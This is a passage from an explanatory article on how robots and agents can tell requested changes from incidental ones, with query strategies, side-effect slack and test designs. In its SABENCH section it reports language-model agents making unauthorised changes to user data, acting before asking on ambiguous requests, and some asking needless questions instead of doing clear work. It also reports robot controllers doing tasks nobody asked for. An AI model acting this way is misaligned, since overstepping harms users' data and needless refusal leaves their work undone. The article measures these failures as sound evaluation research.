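where the maximum is over every other question q′ of the same size and every possible C. In other words, the robot imagines the situation in which it would most wish it had asked something else. It then chooses the question for which that worst case is mildest.

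Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated 6 × 6 grid, with ten clean carpets in random places and at least one path that avoided them all. Walking on carpet was usually quicker, but the robot did not know which carpets the user wanted to keep clean. Across 1,500 trials, their algorithm always found a question with the lowest possible maximum regret, and needed less computation than checking every question. A greedy method that built the question feature by feature did about as well when k was small, but did worse as k grew. When the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, the choice of question hardly mattered. No people took part, and the method assumes that the user answers correctly.

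In an extension, the user could also let the robot open a door provided it closed the door afterwards. The greedy method used both its questions on the same door, asking whether it was locked and whether it had to be closed afterwards. The minimax-regret method asked about the door and the carpet. Closing a door takes only one more step, so knowing whether it could stay open was worth little. Likewise, the kitchen robot shouldn't ask whether it may leave the chair out of place when it can easily put it back.

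The 2018 method assumes that the robot already has a safe plan and wants a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers a robot that has no safe plan yet. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it has found a safe plan or shown that none exists. The order can considerably change how many questions it asks. In one example, there are two plans, and both change feature 1, which the user permits with probability 0.5. One plan also changes feature 2 and the other feature 3, each permitted with probability 0.6. A robot that starts with the features most likely to be permitted asks 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with feature 1, it asks 1.7, because a refusal rules out both plans. In the kitchen, the robot should therefore ask about the chair before anything that matters for only one way of reaching the shelf.

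Finding the best order of questions becomes intractable as the number of features grows, so Zhang and colleagues used an approximation that favours questions that would rule out many plans or remove many obstacles to finding a plan. They report that it came close to the best order with much less computation.

A robot also needs a rule for when to stop asking. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), an agent that is uncertain about its reward can stop asking once its maximum regret falls to an acceptable level. For the kitchen robot, that level would depend on c.

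### How much people will put up with

Zhang and colleagues put safety first, so a robot that finds no safe plan stops and tells the user. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) puts the task first. Its agent reduces side effects only as far as it can within the slack, which is the largest loss in task performance that the user will accept to avoid them. To find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, the agent plans once with every action available and once without the harmful ones, then takes the difference in value. If the direct route to the mug takes 20 seconds and the route around the vase takes 23, the necessary slack is 3 seconds, or 15%.

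In simulated tests with a robot pushing a box and a car driving past puddles, the necessary slack, meaning the performance the agent had to give up to avoid side effects, was usually within 15% of the task's expected cost. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore used 15% in problems where the agent could not avoid all side effects. When they allowed only part of the necessary slack, starting at 40% of it, side effects tended to fall as the allowance grew, while the task's cost changed little. The tests used small simulated worlds and did not measure how much lost performance real users would accept.

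The closest evidence from people is a survey by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*. They analysed 180 valid responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk participants for each of two settings.

| Side effect | Willing to tolerate it |
|---|---|
| Household robot causes a nuisance, such as spraying water on a wall while cleaning the floor | 76.66% |
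| Self-driving car drives fast through potholes, giving a bumpy ride | 87.77% |
| Self-driving car brakes hard at stop signs | 57.22% |

About half the participants said such side effects would not affect their trust in the system. Another 34.44% said their trust in the household robot might fall if the problem continued, and 42.78% said the same about the car. Participants only imagined the side effects, none of which were dangerous. They might react differently to a real one, or to one more serious than a wet wall, such as a vase thrown in the bin.

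Many people were also willing to do some of the work themselves. In the household setting, 74.45% would put down a protective sheet, and of those, 64.39% would pay $10 for it. The kitchen's owner could likewise move the vase to another room before the robot starts, which removes the risk without the robot needing any information about vases.

### Asking with two pictures

A robot without language can ask by showing the owner two pictures of how the kitchen might look when it has finished and letting the owner point to one. It can make the pictures by editing its current view. Both show the mug on the shelf and the vase in its place, but only the first shows the newspaper on the table. The pictures should differ in only one respect. If the vase were also missing from the second picture, an owner who chose it might have been thinking only of the newspaper.

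The robot can offer one kitchen with the vase and one without, so this choice can be evidence of whether the person wants the vase, unlike the choice of the old photograph.

Pictures may also be easier to understand than the robot's own description of the scene. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person understands the features the robot asks about. But finding representations that people can interpret is "largely an open problem", according to the survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar. Neither group tested picture-based questions.

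A choice between two pictures answers at most one yes-or-no question, but twenty uncertain differences allow more than a million end scenes. Like the photograph, an end scene doesn't show where the newspaper went. It also omits steps along the way, such as moving the chair and putting it back. If the image editor accidentally erases the vase from both pictures, the owner may seem to approve of its removal whichever one they choose, so the robot should check both pictures for such mistakes before showing them.

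### When the robot does not know the harm

One objection is that H is unknown for exactly the objects the robot does not understand. It may know that newspapers are cheap but not what a strange piece of pottery is worth.

The robot often doesn't need to know H exactly. Asking is better than acting whenever H is greater than c/(1 − p). At p = 0.68 this limit is 1.09, so if holding back is worse than asking, the robot should ask the owner both when H is 2 and when it is 2,000. When the robot is unsure of H, it should use the average of the possible harms, weighted by their probabilities. A small chance of a large harm can account for most of that average. If there is a 10% chance that the pottery is worth 50 and it is otherwise worth 0.5, the average is 5.45, which is above the limit. Zhang and colleagues' policy of treating unknown features as locked is the extreme version of this caution.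 It leads to more wrongful refusals, but the owner can see that a job is undone and repeat the request.

The objection is more serious when the robot doesn't detect its own misunderstanding. Saisubramanian and colleagues' survey of the field describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and caught it. A cleaning robot has good reason to believe that its owner wants dust removed and that removing it does no harm. With those values of p and H, the robot would act under the rule.

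Asking does not always help either. In the 2022 simulations, Saisubramanian and colleagues gave the agent a description of the world that lacked the features that determined whether an action did harm, such as the type of floor under the box. The agent could then get conflicting answers about actions it could not tell apart, and it became worse at avoiding side effects. Yes-or-no answers also left out how severe the harm was, so when the simulated user disapproved of every side effect, the agent could not tell mild ones from severe ones. This hurt its performance when it had to cause one or the other.

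The robot can reduce H by choosing an action that somebody can undo, even if it doesn't know what the object is. Putting the pottery in a cupboard might do a harm of 1 if the owner wanted it left out, compared with 50 for throwing it away. At p = 0.81, the expected loss would fall from 9.5 to 0.19, and the robot could clear the table without asking. Choosing such an action doesn't help if the robot drops a fragile object.

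### When the owner stops looking

People who face frequent questions may start to approve everything. The rule assumes correct answers, so it has to change if the owner sometimes says yes without looking. Suppose this happens with probability e. The expected loss from asking and then following the answer is

c + e(1 − p)H

For the newspaper, the loss from asking is 0.35 + 0.64e, so asking is better than acting straight away unless the owner approves without looking more than 45% of the time. For the vase, if the robot is unsure how old it is and p is 0.44, the loss from asking is 0.35 + 28e, against 0.44 for leaving the vase alone. Asking is then worthwhile only if the owner approves without looking less than about once in 300 questions. So as careless approval becomes more common, asking stops being worthwhile first for the objects where a mistake would do the most harm.

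The robot can allow for this by treating a yes as evidence rather than proof. If e is 0.05, a yes raises the probability that the owner wants the vase gone from 0.44 to 0.94. That is still below the vase's threshold of 0.98, so the robot should leave it where it is.

Forcing the owner to look adds a burden. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with consent screens for a children's app. Participants in the groups with more enforced reading and retakes were more likely to find the process burdensome, although the association was modest. That burden raises c in the rule. Frequent questions can thus raise both c and e, so their number matters. Saisubramanian and colleagues' simulated agents needed about 500 randomly chosen questions to reduce side effects substantially. At 0.35 each, those questions would burden the owner as much as 175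 undone requests.

A choice between two pictures gives some protection against careless answers, because it has no "yes" button to press out of habit. If the robot varies which picture is on the left, an owner who points without looking will choose the one without the vase only half the time. Before doing anything it cannot undo, the robot could show the pair again with the sides swapped and hold back if the answers disagree. This adds a question, so it makes sense only where H is large. The robot could instead offer a picture in which the vase stands in an open cupboard, so that a careless answer would leave the vase where the owner can find it.

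## Testing whether the agent tells the two apart

A robot that weighs expected losses can still make mistakes in a kitchen, because its probabilities may be wrong or its planner may ignore them. A tester has to run it in kitchens where it's already known which changes were requested, and count how often it mistakes a requested change for an accidental one and how often it does the reverse.

Most rearrangement benchmarks can't detect a wrongful authorisation. *Visual Room Rearrangement* (Weihs, Deitke and colleagues, 2021) lets an agent explore a simulated room, then changes the position or openness of up to five objects and has the agent restore them. Its strictest partial score is the share of misplaced objects that the agent put right, but it drops to zero if anything that started in place ends up out of place. Under that score, as under a literal reading of the photograph, the agent would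 be penalised for disturbing the kettle but not the vase. *Embodied Scene Rearrangement Planning* (2026) gives the agent an overhead picture of the target layout and creates the starting layout by moving up to six objects away from it. The task again includes every difference, so an agent that copies the goal exactly gets full marks on both benchmarks.

Scores based on the final scene also miss what happens along the way. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* that household benchmarks can exaggerate performance for this reason.

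### Changing the picture but not the request

In one set of trials, the owner always wants the mug on the shelf and the newspaper out, and tells the robot so in the same way each time, perhaps with a mask or a sentence. Only the goal image varies. The tester starts with a control image that shows the present kitchen with only those two changes. Each further image adds one incidental difference: the vase is missing, the chair is 40 cm from its present position, or the light comes from another direction. The last image combines all these differences.

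The control image helps separate wrongful authorisations from accidents. Suppose the vase ends up broken or in the bin in 3 of 100 trials with the control image, and in 20 of 100 with an image that lacks the vase. If everything else is the same, the vase's absence from the image accounts for about 17 of those 20.

Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, show the value of planting differences one at a time. They trained eight types of agent to find a named object, such as a bed, in five simulated houses. They then changed each house's appearance but kept its floor plan, object positions and 25 starting poses the same. Before using a changed house, they checked in the simulator that the agent could still reach the same parts of the floor.

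| What changed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 |
| Clutter | 0.94 |
| Lighting | 0.92 |
| Look of other objects | 0.90 |
| Sky | 0.89 |
| Look of the goal object | 0.86 |
| Walls, floors and ceilings | 0.66 |

One agent, which learned directly from pixels by trial and error, had a weakness that doesn't show in the averages. Its success fell from 0.94 to 0.58 when only the goal object looked different, although the swap shifted the image's colours by about one step on a scale of 0 to 255. New lighting shifted them by about five steps and didn't lower the agent's success. A tester therefore can't judge whether a planted difference will matter by how much it alters the picture.

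The effects don't simply add up either. For the same agent, the losses from the separate changes totaled 94 percentage points, but the loss from making all the changes together was only 64. For another agent, the separate losses totaled 34 points and the combined loss was 45. The kitchen test therefore needs the image that combines all the changes. Results also varied between houses. New surfaces lowered average success from 0.96 to 0.87 in one house and from 0.90 to 0.32 in another, so 100 trials in a single kitchen are a poor guide to other kitchens.

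Srivastava and colleagues specified the goal with a word, not an image, and their agents could not move anything. Their results are therefore relevant to designing the test, but not to estimating how often a robot would throw away a vase.

The tester should also compare the goal image files pixel by pixel to check that they differ only where intended, because changes too small to see can matter. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, found that such changes to a goal image can redirect a planner, while random noise of twice the size has little effect. Those changes were deliberate, and ordinary editing is unlikely to produce them by chance. But the tester should not take a robot's tolerance of random noise as evidence that nobody could mislead it.

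### Changing the request but not the picture

A robot that always bins newspapers and keeps vases would pass every trial so far while ignoring the owner. To catch it, the tester keeps the kitchen and the goal image the same and changes what the owner wants. One owner wants the newspaper gone and the vase kept, while another wants the opposite because of an article in the newspaper.

The tester also has to give the robot evidence of which owner it is working for, such as a mask, a sentence or a record of the owner's earlier corrections. Trying each kind separately shows which ones the robot can use. In some trials the tester should supply no evidence, and the robot should then ask or leave both objects alone.

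Robot controllers can do badly when given an unfamiliar request in a familiar scene. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took room layouts from LIBERO, a common set of simulated manipulation tasks, and wrote new instructions that a robot could carry out there. They tested three controllers that had already learned the standard tasks.

| Controller | Success on standard tasks | Success on new instructions | Did the old task instead |
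|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Low success on the new instructions could partly reflect a lack of skill, since some involved objects that were not in the controllers' latest training. The last column is harder to explain that way, because there the robot competently did something nobody had asked for. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from one group of scenes, average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. When they deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of the standard tasks, so its 97.1% success rate is weak evidence that it follows instructions.

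*InstructMove* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its test used 100 fixed scenes and varied only the instruction. When the instruction was blank or named an object that was not there, the controller often picked something up anyway. Both studies gave instructions in words, so neither shows how a controller would treat a goal image, but the same comparison would work with one.

### Scoring 100 kitchen trials

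Suppose the mug is already on the shelf, and each of the two owners gets 50 trials. Every trial then contains one requested change and one incidental difference. The numbers below are invented. For the last two robots, assume no trial contains both errors.

| Robot | Kitchen matches photograph | Request carried out | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful authorisations | Trials with neither error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
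| Copies the photograph | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always bins newspapers, always keeps vases | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Uses the evidence cautiously | 2 | 80 | 20 | 2 | 78 |
| Uses the evidence boldly | 18 | 96 | 4 | 18 | 78 |

Batra and colleagues favour a single main score for rearrangement because it is simple and makes agents easy to rank, but here the choice of score determines the ranking. If the score is how often the request was carried out, the robot that copies the photograph comes first with 100%, although in every trial it removed something the owner wanted to keep. That robot would also get a perfect score if only wrongful refusals were counted, and the robot that does nothing would get one if only wrongful authorisations were counted.

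A better summary compares how the robot treats the same difference when the owner wants it removed and when the owner doesn't. Let r₁ be the share of requested changes the robot makes, and r₀ the share of incidental differences it removes. Then

discrimination = r₁ − r₀ = 1 − (wrongful refusal rate) − (wrongful authorisation rate)

A robot that ignores the evidence acts the same way for both owners, so with equal numbers of mirrored trials its r₁ equals its r₀ and it scores zero. The first three robots in the table all score zero. The cautious robot scores 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78, and the bold one scores 0.96 − 0.18 = 0.78.

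So this score identifies the robots that ignore the owner, but neither it nor the number of trials without an error can separate the cautious robot from the bold one. The illustrative losses used earlier were 1 for an undone request, 2 for a newspaper wrongly removed and 50 for a vase. If half of each robot's wrongful authorisations involve the vase, the cautious robot's total loss is 20 + 2 + 50 = 72, and the bold robot's is 4 + 18 + 450 = 472. The tester should therefore report both error counts, broken down by object.

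Questions need their own column, because a robot that asks has made neither error, and one that asks about everything would otherwise look perfect. A request can also go unfinished because the robot tried to lift the newspaper and dropped it, not because it wrongly refused. Fang and colleagues recorded whether the gripper touched the right object as well as whether it finished the task, which helps to distinguish failed attempts from refusals. The tester should record accidental damage separately, in both failed and successful trials.

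Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, provide an example of this last kind of scoring. They placed 6 to 15 obstacles in the path of a simulated two-armed robot. They counted a collision if an object outside the task moved more than 1 cm or turned more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or if the robot kept pressing on the furniture with a force above 10 newtons. A light touch therefore didn't count. The best controller completed 61% of the cluttered trials, but only 48% without a collision, and it had a collision in 32% of all trials. These three figures are enough to fill in the whole picture:

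| | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 48% | 13% |
| Task failed | 20% | 19% |

Li and colleagues found that more than half the collisions happened in failed trials. The collision rate was 19% on single-skill tasks and 32% on tasks that chain two to four skills, and failed trials accounted for the whole increase. A tester who checked for damage only after successful trials would have missed the increase.

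The tester also can't conclude from a count of zero that the robot never removes a vase the owner wants to keep. Only 50 of the 100 kitchen trials give it the chance, and a robot that makes this mistake 6% of the time would still get through all 50 without one about once in every 22 runs of the test. To rule out a rate of 1% with similar confidence, the tester would need about 300 such trials without a mistake, preferably in many different kitchens.

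### What a similar test found in office agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies much of this scoring to language-model agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets. In its benchmark, SABENCH, the agent uses software tools to carry out a written request rather than match a goal image. Each of the 201 tasks specifies exactly which changes the user has authorised, as the kitchen test must.

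After each run, a program collects the set W of changes that the agent made to stored data. It repeats them from the starting state to check whether the agent met the goal, then separately works out the collateral damage:

D = W \ (A ∪ A₀)

Here A is the set of changes the user authorised, and A₀ covers minor bookkeeping, such as marking an email as read after answering it. The backslash means "leaving out". In one task, the user wants a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models tested met this goal but also added a comment to a linked support ticket, so D contains that comment.

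Of 2,211 runs, one for each model on each task, 15.2% caused collateral damage. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% did. The risk was highest when the request was ambiguous, for example when the user wanted to forward Alice's email and two of her emails had the same subject. Agents should have asked before changing anything in these tasks, but they made a change first in 38.8% of runs. In the other tasks, 8.4% of runs caused collateral damage.

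The 12.8% includes ambiguous tasks, which have no goal conditions. Every run on them automatically counts as meeting the goal, even one that forwards the wrong email. Without those tasks, the figure falls to 4.1%, so agents that completed a clear request overstepped it much less often than the 12.8% suggests.

The benchmark does show that agents with similar success rates can differ widely in how often they cause collateral damage. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but caused collateral damage in 23.9% and 7.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest damage rate, at 5.5%, but it asked a needless question instead of doing the job in 17.3% of the clear tasks, more than any other model. Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 2.6%, with a damage rate of 12.4%.

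The same trade-off appeared when the researchers told three models to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. On a harder subset of tasks, collateral damage fell by 52 to 71%, but the models met the goal 13 to 17 percentage points less often. A benchmark that measured only success would have shown the drop in success but not the reduction in damage.

SABENCH also depends on its authors' judgement of what each request permits. To check that judgement, three people assessed 106 possible changes without seeing the benchmark's labels. A majority gave a definite answer on 78, and 72 of those answers matched the labels. The remaining 28 changes had no such majority. The kitchen tester should expect similar disputes, perhaps over whether the robot should put the chair back, and should settle the answers with several people before the trials begin. Cases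 they can't agree on belong in a separate count.

### Tracing a failure to the step that caused it

The error counts don't show which step went wrong, but the tester can narrow it down by giving the robot the correct result of one step at a time, in order. For example, if the robot still bins the vase when given a correct list of differences, but no longer does so when also given the correct authorised set, the fault lies in how it judges the request. Liu and Ding used the same approach when they ran candidate actions in the simulator to rule out prediction errors.

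One fault can hide another. If a planner fault stops the robot from lifting anything, the robot will never throw away the vase, even if it has wrongly authorised that change. The tester should rerun the whole set of trials after each repair. The table gives a likely cause for each symptom and a check that would confirm it.

| Symptom | Step that probably failed | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
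| The arm matches the photograph, but the object hasn't moved | Comparing the images: the arm and background outweigh the object in the distance | Divide the distance by region, then score only the object, using outcomes from the simulator |
| The robot stands still | Penalty or permissions: the weight is too high, or the robot may not move the chair | Set the weight to zero in simulation. If the robot still doesn't move, take the chair away |
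| The robot reverses a change that someone has just made | Baseline: it still describes the kitchen at the start | Add the person's change to the baseline and repeat the trial |
| The robot removes a new object, such as the vase | Judging the request: it took the object's absence from the photograph as a wish | Tell the robot when the object arrived, or add the object to the goal image |
| The robot removes an object that is not in its authorised set | Goal distance: it still includes differences outside the set | Limit the distance to the requested changes and repeat the trial |
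| The robot puts the mug on the shelf, then back on the table | Baseline: it leaves out the requested change | Edit the baseline, and run the conveyor-belt test with the same penalty |
| The robot breaks the vase as often with the control image as without it | Planning: nothing protects objects outside the request | Add a penalty for disturbing the vase and see whether the route changes |
| The robot treats both owners alike | Judging the request: it ignores the evidence | Swap the two owners' evidence and keep the images the same |
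| The robot opens the blinds to match the morning light | Listing the differences: the light is still on the list | Match the lighting in the two images and repeat the trial |
| The robot asks about almost everything | Deciding when to ask: it sets the cost of a question too low, or its probabilities are too uncertain | Compare its probabilities with the known answers, then raise the cost of a question |
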